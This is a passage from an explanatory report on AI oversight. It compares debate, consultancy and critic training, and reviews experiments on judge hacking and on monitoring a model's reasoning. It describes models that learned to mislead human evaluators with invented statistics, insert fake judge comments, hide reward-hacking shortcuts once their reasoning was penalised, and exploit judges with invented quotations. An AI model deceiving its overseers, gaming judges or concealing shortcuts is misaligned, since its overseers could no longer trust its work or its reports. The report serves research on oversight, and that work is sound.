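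Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, and much of this seems to be because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. Relying on a single AI adviser was fairly safe in 2023 partly because the AI lied badly, so this result is not a reason to trust later models.

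### More persuasive models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested what happens as AIs get better at persuasion. They used similar questions and also hid the stories from the judges. To make a model more persuasive without retraining it, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most convincing.

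With the strongest of these experts, human judges scored 88% after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% respectively. Human judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their own verdicts. After debates, they were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94%.

| Experiment | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
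|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds, story available | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | about 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

As the experts became more persuasive, the AI judges' accuracy rose with debate and fell with consultancy. The added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more in debate, but it helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants had more to gain on wrong answers because the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for right ones.

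This is the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' argument. If it holds generally, an overseer who relies on one adviser will be worse off as that adviser improves, while an overseer who hears a debate will be better off. But Kenton and colleagues later studied nine tasks and found only a small increase in accuracy as debaters got stronger.

### How much came from the quotes

A judge who can't see a story learns a lot from genuine excerpts, whoever supplies them. Khan and colleagues used AI judges to try to separate the benefit of quotes from that of arguments. The experts could only quote from the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third. In both debate and consultancy, judges were most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy because it helped the side with the wrong answer.

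In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that the verified quotes contributed more than the arguments did. They also point out that extra rounds didn't help Khan and colleagues' AI judges. If the benefit had come from debaters exposing flaws in each other's cases, accuracy should have risen once the debaters could respond to each other.

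Most of the gain on these questions probably came from access to the hidden text, but the opponent still helped by choosing some of the passages the judge saw. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the two debaters combined, and their sessions lasted longer, so judges saw 5.8% of the story in a consultancy and 3.5% in a debate. Judges were still less accurate in the consultancies, so the passages quoted in debates seem to have been more useful.

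An overseer can use verified quotes wherever a program can confirm a quotation, as it can for code, logs and version histories. Elsewhere, most of the protection is lost. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right.

### Tasks with nothing to hide

Overseers can see much of what they judge. The engineer can open any of the forty files but has difficulty understanding them. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested questions about mathematics, logic, science and images as well as reading questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and models, most of them weaker, judged them in place of people.

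Debate beat consultancy on each type of task. It compared less favorably with having the judge answer the question alone. When the text was hidden, debate helped most judges, but giving them the text helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate helped the moderately weak judges little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it.

A good argument also doesn't help a judge who can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case.

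### An adviser that has to be wrong half the time

Debate outperforms consultancy because the researchers made their consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real model usually argues for its own best answer, which is often right. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case. A consultant assigned a random answer to defend imitates a model that has learned from RLHF only to sound right. This is useful for planning, but comparing debate with it exaggerates how much an overseer would gain by adding an opponent to a mostly reliable model.

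With human consultants, judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. At those rates, if the consultant had been right in 86% of cases, the judges' overall accuracy would have been roughly 0.86 × 88% + 0.14 × 60%, or 84%, the same as with debate. Real judges would probably trust a more reliable consultant more, which would help them when the consultant was right and hurt them when the consultant was wrong.

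In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the AI picks the answer it will defend, as a fairer comparison. As Recchia and colleagues describe the proposal, developers then train the AI to convince an evaluator, using the evaluator's confidence in the AI's answer as the reward. Roger considers this training important because open consultancy would be too easy to beat without it. Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without the training. So did Recchia and colleagues, who conclude that even this easier version is hard to beat reliably.

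For their test, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. The model's choice was right for 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. They compared these consultancies with open debate, in which one AI defends its own choice and the other has to oppose it.

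With open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. With open debate, they were slightly less accurate when the AI had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it hadn't.

Overall, judges were no more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy. On questions with a hidden text, they were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate. A fairer baseline therefore removes most of debate's advantage in average accuracy, but leaves its advantage in catching the model's errors.

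### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as their main baseline and changed the debate format to match it. One AI proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees, so neither AI has to defend a position it would reject. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were competitive programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution.

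Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' performance by macro-F1, the average of their separate scores on correct and incorrect solutions. This is a better measure of oversight than accuracy. If 70% of the solutions were correct, a judge who approved everything would have an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because its score on the incorrect solutions would be zero.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. The last two columns below show how often judges worked through the problem themselves instead of summarising what they had been told. These rates come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

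| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

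The gain for the first pair depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions it was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with them, so those gains might shrink too.

Wherever debate helped, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input that the critic said would make the program fail. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once they had a critic, and treated its opinion as something to report.

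Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, including those in which debate failed, so this difference alone can't explain when debate works. A critic has to be better than the judge, not just good at criticism in general.

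Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with consultancy, and rejected correct solutions about as often. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant who also argued for its own solution gave the judge more advocacy but no independent check, and didn't close the gap.

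Rebuttals did not measurably improve judges' scores. When judges saw only the opening statements, their scores on the successful pairs were statistically indistinguishable from those after a full debate, and 94 to 99% of the individual verdicts were the same. For tasks like these, an overseer could ask for one independent critique, check its claims, and skip the rest of the debate. Irving and colleagues expected much of debate's benefit to come from the back-and-forth, and that may still be true for questions too complicated for one critique to settle.

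### When the judge already has a view

Judges in the hidden-story experiments began with almost no opinion, but overseers often start with one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They had about half the participants in each group start with the wrong general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

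The study split 507 participants into five groups, so each comparison involves far fewer people. In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct answers) to 57.6% (53 correct answers), a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but participants became more confident.

The debate group's low starting score makes its improvement less impressive. The group began almost nine points below the 50% that guessing would give, so people who abandoned their first answers and guessed at random would have improved by about that much. It also started ten points below the consultancy group, so the two groups' final scores differed by less than their gains did. Still, people who read a debate corrected some of their mistakes, while people who talked to a lone consultant didn't.

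Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on their first question. The p-value was 1.0 after correction for the number of tests, so the data provide no real evidence of transfer. The researchers also point out that this group scored about the same as the main debate group, but the uncertainty in that comparison is around 14 points either way, which is too wide to show that the two groups learned equally well.

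When the researchers pooled several people's answers after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy.

Results for AI judges were mixed. After a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already. An overseer who hands the judging to a weaker AI can't assume that a debate will help that AI as much as it would help a person.

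### What an overseer with one source is missing

An overseer who hears from only one AI has to notice its errors without help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that this is difficult. When people had little confidence in their own view, AIs persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. An engineer reading unfamiliar code would usually lack that confidence.

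A single source can still be good enough on average. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 jobs, of which 900 are sound. An engineer who hears only from the agent might approve 95% of the sound jobs and 80% of the unsound ones. An engineer who also hears from an opponent might approve 85% of the sound jobs and 40% of the unsound ones. These rates are invented but follow the pattern Kenton and colleagues found.

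| What the engineer hears | Sound jobs approved | Unsound jobs approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only | 855 | 80 | 875 |
| The agent and an opponent | 765 | 40 | 825 |

The opponent makes the engineer's decisions less accurate overall but halves the number of false acceptances. That reduction may not justify sending 90 more good jobs back for another look when the work is converting test files, but it probably does when the engineer is deciding whether a model is safe to release.

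Adding a second AI won't always help even this much. Before relying on a critic, an overseer could try it on past cases with known answers, to see whether it finds mistakes that the overseer misses. The overseer also has to be able to check the critic's objections. If both AIs make claims that nobody can verify, the overseer, like Goldman's novice, has to choose between two experts by how well they argue.

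None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, either. Training could teach them to exploit a judge's systematic errors (judge hacking) or to hide a flaw in an argument too complicated to refute. Debaters built from the same model may also overlook the same flaw.

A debate also isn't an independent channel, because AIs still write all the arguments and choose all the evidence. But it does stop one AI from controlling everything the overseer sees. In the deleted test example, the opponent helps most by giving the location of the old line. The engineer can then open the previous version of the file, read the test, and search the new code for anything that does the same job.

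## What training for approval does to explanations and arguments

Developers often use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training. Each approval then makes the system more likely to give similar answers, explanations and arguments in future. Debate experiments that don't train the debaters this way can't show how thousands of rounds of approval would change their arguments.

### Why approval rewards convincing answers

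Training by reinforcement usually works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, which differ partly by chance.
2. A judge scores each answer.
3. The training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers, and others like them, more likely.
4. The process repeats with new requests.

Suppose the overnight agent deletes a test and then writes eight summaries of the job, five of which mention the deletion. A judge who sees only the summaries will probably prefer the other three. Because the training algorithm only compares scores, the agent will then mention deletions slightly less often, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone or notice the judge's mistake.

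A little arithmetic shows how strong this pressure can be. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. Then:

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × f

If the model is right 60% of the time and the judge approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the approval rate is 70%. Raising the model's accuracy by ten points would add five points of approval. Making its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge approved 50% of them instead of 40%, would add four. Training for approval would therefore reward the model almost as much for being more convincing when wrong as for being right more often, and being more convincing may be much easier to learn.

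Training increasingly favours persuasion over accuracy as it goes on. Once the judge approves 70% of wrong answers, raising the model's accuracy by ten percentage points raises approval by only two points, while getting the judge to approve ten percentage points more of the wrong answers still raises it by four. Hard tasks also favour persuasion, because the model gives more wrong answers that the judge could be persuaded to approve.

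Judge hacking relies on the judge's systematic errors, because a model can't learn to trigger mistakes that happen at random. If a judge reliably trusts statistics, long answers or a confident tone, the model can learn to supply them.

### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on people. They trained two small models, one to answer two-option reading questions and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs for difficult coding problems. Evaluators judged answers each model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which version wrote them.

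Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the reading model on two rewards. One was built to match the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments, and the other to match votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two models. No large collection of human ratings existed for the programs, so the researchers used a stand-in reward that gave a program a score of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The stand-in matched the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators matched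 each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
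| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. Their effort hadn't dropped, since on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained one often invented something irrelevant or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its false statistics looked authoritative. One evaluator wrote "Agree!" and cited the statistics as the reason.

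The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to writing tests. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the problem's full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. Training had not used the evaluators' tests, so the model had apparently learned what people tend to check.

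When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so training itself wasn't the problem.

The researchers also tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programming model. The probe may have failed because that model had merely learned to write convincing programs and had no hidden plan to detect.

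The models had 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model misleads a careful reviewer. The programming result also depends on the stand-in reward, though human evaluators supplied the verdicts in the table. The experiment does establish that a standard training method can make a model's mistakes harder to notice without anyone intending it.

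### AI judges can be fooled too

Developers now often use a model as the judge during training, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An AI judge is cheaper than a person and doesn't get tired, but it makes systematic errors of its own.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on grade-school mathematics. Eight models served as judges, and each saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller trained model's answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy dropped to 2%.

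The accepted mistakes were often ordinary. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer.

None of the 12 pairings of model and judge gained more than four percentage points of accuracy on average. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, it gained about five points. The smaller model showed no clear gain with that reward also, so its lack of progress can't be due entirely to the judge.

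Wang found that judge hacking was more closely linked to how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training than to how much more capable the model was than the judge. Judges that were better at this ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. But 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations formally. In nearly all of them, the judge was also at least as large as the model, while overseers of very capable models can expect the opposite.

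### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Overseers read a model's written reasoning to catch behaviour that its answer doesn't reveal, as when the coding agent noted a deleted test in its reasoning but not in its closing message. If developers also reward or penalise the reasoning, training pushes the model to write reasoning that wins approval, as it already does with answers.

In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking also apply to what the model wrote in its reasoning, as Dragan and Popa describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and not part of any production model.

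Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An overseer who tracked only the telltale words would have concluded that the penalty had removed more than half of the cheating, when cheating had increased.

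In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from small runs at one company.

Reading the reasoning was still worthwhile, because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts even after the faulty training. But an overseer could no longer treat reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts as a sign that the model had taken none, or compare this model's rate of admitted shortcuts with another's. To do either, the overseer would need to know whether training had ever put pressure on the reasoning, and only the developer can say. Google itself may not have known until someone noticed the mistake.

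Developers are strongly tempted to penalise bad reasoning because reading a model's reasoning is such an effective way to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model, o3-mini, hacking its rewards in coding tasks, and that it did so far more effectively by reading o3-mini's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when training was light. But under enough pressure, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions, as *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on OpenAI's work, points out. Its rule is to train on the final result and never on the method used to detect misbehaviour.

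This rule prevents the overseer from penalising a shortcut when the only sign of it is that the model mentioned it, because the penalty would also fall on the mention. The overseer can instead use the information to fix the task. The engineer who learns from an agent's reasoning that it deletes awkward tests could make the job fail automatically whenever the number of tests falls. This would give the agent a reason to stop deleting tests without adding a reason to leave deletions out of its reasoning.

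### Training a critic alongside the model

If training only one side to persuade rewards convincing mistakes, training an opponent to expose them might counter that. An early attempt to train debaters, in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success a year later, on questions about stories the judges couldn't see. Its debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the study didn't test whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

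Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems like those in a difficult American school competition. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

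In the one-sided version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who read the solution and wrote a critique for the judge. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

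The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in either version, so they could measure how the judge's reliability changed. On their scale, 1 means perfect verdicts and 0 means verdicts unrelated to the truth.

Under one-sided training, the judge became steadily less reliable. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. Under debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for one-sided training and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between one-sided training and training on the correct answers.

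Two points is a small improvement, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer with an answer key could stop one-sided training at its peak and lose little, but a developer without one would see only the rising reward, which looks like progress, and would keep training past that point.

Under one-sided training, the solver used fairly crude tricks. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of solutions, and later in almost all of them. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate version, the solver stopped inserting fake comments, but it still skipped steps and sometimes claimed the problem was flawed.

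Other remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, much as RLHF does with human raters, led to faster hacking than showing it one. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. A critic that didn't train alongside the solver gave no advantage over one-sided training, so the critic probably has to keep learning as the solver's mistakes change.

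Kenton and colleagues tested debate with an even weaker judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to reply in under fifty words. The model learned to exploit this judge faster, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of the loss. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, but they used stronger judges and untrained debaters.

The training rewards also overrode the instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it complied at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, because correct solutions were easier to defend. The same thing happened under one-sided training, so this benefit wasn't specific to debate. A misleading aim a model acquired in earlier training might be much harder to override than an instruction.

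### Why the critic needed a word limit

A trained critic can exploit the judge too. In the first debate runs, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to be swayed by length, so a long list of objections worked whether or not any of them mattered.

If the judge rejects nearly everything, the debate is little use for training, because a correct solution earns little more reward than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. The limit makes the critic choose its best objection, which the judge has a reasonable chance of checking.

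But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error, the kind an overseer most needs help with. Even at 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some similar way.

Even with the limit, the critic was not honest in the ordinary sense. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned points only when the judge voted against the solution. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The debate worked because each side's objections could hurt the other, and an overseer who read only the critic's statement would have been badly informed.

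Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as determined by the answer key. The critic learned this slowly, but the same model learned well when it was rewarded just for stating whether a solution was right. The model could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

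A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver's accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. The critic condemned solutions in harsh, general terms, sometimes after agreeing with them, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues cite the difficulty of the problems as a key difference. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, so they limited how much it could reason before answering. The two teams also used different models and judges, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

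Whether Wells and colleagues' training succeeded depends on what it was for. A developer who only wants a model that is better at mathematics can discard the critic and keep the improved solver, but an overseer who wants to know whether a particular solution is right needs the verdicts, which were getting worse. These errors led the judge to reject good work, which is safer than approving bad work, but people who learn that a critic objects to everything will eventually stop listening to it.

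All of these experiments used mathematics, where an answer is definitely right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder for a judge to detect in subjective matters. The judge in these experiments was also closely related to the model it judged, unlike a human overseer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A perfectly trained critic could still lose to a wrong argument if it couldn't find the mistake. Irving and colleagues' version of debate requires the opponent to find it. In the debate about counting primes, for example, the opponent has to know the correct count for each half of the range. If the range is too large for either AI to count, the opponent may be sure that the total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error.

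In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks a claim into many smaller claims, at least one of them false, so that finding the false one would take an impractical amount of computation. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns nothing from the objection. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so training could plausibly lead debaters to them.

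One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. That is an enormous amount of work, and it gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge has to look at only one small point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different division of labour:

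1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim, in the same way, until it reaches something a person can judge.

The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. If the prover hid the flaw so well that even the prover can't find it, the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced.

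Suppose the prover claims that the overnight conversion preserved every check in forty files, and offers one smaller claim per file. The estimator judges that a check may be missing but can't tell where, so it gives each claim a probability of 97.5%. If the files are independent of each other, the chance that all forty claims are true is 0.975 to the 40th power, or about 36%. The estimator can therefore cast serious doubt on the whole conversion while rating each individual claim as very likely true.

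The same arithmetic can lead the method to reject a true claim. If the conversion was perfect but the prover couldn't demonstrate this file by file, small doubts about each file would combine to make the true claim look unlikely. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. In the forty-file example, the prover would have to add overlapping evidence, such as tests of the whole login system, so that the conclusion didn't depend on any single doubtful file.

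An honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument made of claims it can settle. An honest estimator will win on average against a dishonest prover whether or not there is a stable argument, with roughly comparable computing effort. So when the prover has no such argument, the method rejects some good work instead of approving bad work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust arguments that depend on precise combinations of rough judgements anyway. This seems right for fuzzy questions, but a long mathematical proof may also depend on every one of its steps, and some correct results may have no stable argument that a model could find.

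The theory also assumes that people judge the final small claims accurately and that both players use near-optimal strategies. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which defined stability incorrectly.

Training may not produce the strategies that the theory describes, so a method that is sound for ideal players can fail with trained ones. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on reasoning tasks with long texts and verifiable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

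### Juries of several judges

Judges should be harder to hack when a model has to convince several of them at once. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) recommends combining several judges, updating their instructions, and training them on the answers that fooled them.

A jury helps more when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent and all three have to agree, they will accept only 2.7%. But that rate applies to the wrong answers the model gives before training, and training makes answers that win votes more common. Over time, a larger share of the model's mistakes will be ones that fool all three judges. A jury delays this, possibly until after training ends.

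Having a single model vote repeatedly adds little protection. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times on every solution, which evened out its random errors, but the one-sided model still exploited it because the judge made the same systematic errors each time.

Judges from different developers may be a better choice. Wang found that judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families differed greatly in how easily the same small model could fool them. Training the small model against the best judge produced about 37% of the further errors that judge could have made, compared with 85% for the worst. But Wang trained each model against only one judge, so the results don't show whether an answer that fooled one judge would have fooled the others.

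*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* reports that models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write adversarial answers that exploit the judge. These answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used test with a different AI judge. Some tricks apparently work on many AI judges, so a jury made up only of AIs could be unanimous and wrong. Adding a person might help, since people and models probably fall for different tricks, but Wen and colleagues' results show that models can learn to fool people too.

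### Training for legibility

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval training made programs harder to read. Developers can instead reward answers that are easy to check. They want the judge to approve more of the correct answers (a higher a in the approval formula) and fewer of the wrong ones (a lower f).

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this with grade-school mathematics, repeating three training steps. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In a separate "sneaky" role, the larger model also learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted, and the verifier then trained on those too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this work to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover.

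Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with little time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, though no person had taken part in the training. Rewarding only correct answers had made solutions harder to follow, so it seems legibility has to be rewarded separately.

People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, which contained convincing mistakes. The same training taught the model to write both these and clear solutions, so developers have to be sure which kind it is producing when they use it.

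The verifier kept learning, which is the important difference from one-sided training. Wang's judges and the judge used by Kenton and colleagues were frozen, so a model could keep exploiting any weakness it found in them. But a verifier can learn from its mistakes only if someone can tell it which solutions were wrong, so Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers. Overseers would have to train the model on such problems and hope that it keeps writing clearly when the answers are unknown.

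A clear solution also doesn't have to be faithful to how the model reached it. A mathematical answer is correct if each step of its proof holds. Similarly, an engineer could go through a clear list of where each check from the old tests is now, and find the missing one, without learning why the agent deleted it.

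## AI summaries, critics and assistants between overseer and model

The engineer whose agent worked overnight can use other AI tools instead of relying on the agent's own report. These tools could summarise the record of the job, criticise the finished code, test how the agent behaves on similar jobs, or watch for manipulation while the engineer questions the agent. They all save time by showing the engineer less information than they process.

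| Tool | What goes in | What the overseer sees | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | The full record of a job | A page or less | Events that the tool left out |
| Critic | A finished piece of work | A list of objections | Flaws the critic missed, or real objections among false ones |
| Auditing agent | Access to a model and a question about it | A report with selected examples | Behaviour the agent never looked for |
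| Conversation monitor | The messages between a person and a model | Occasional private warnings | Facts that nobody mentioned in the conversation |

### What a summary leaves out

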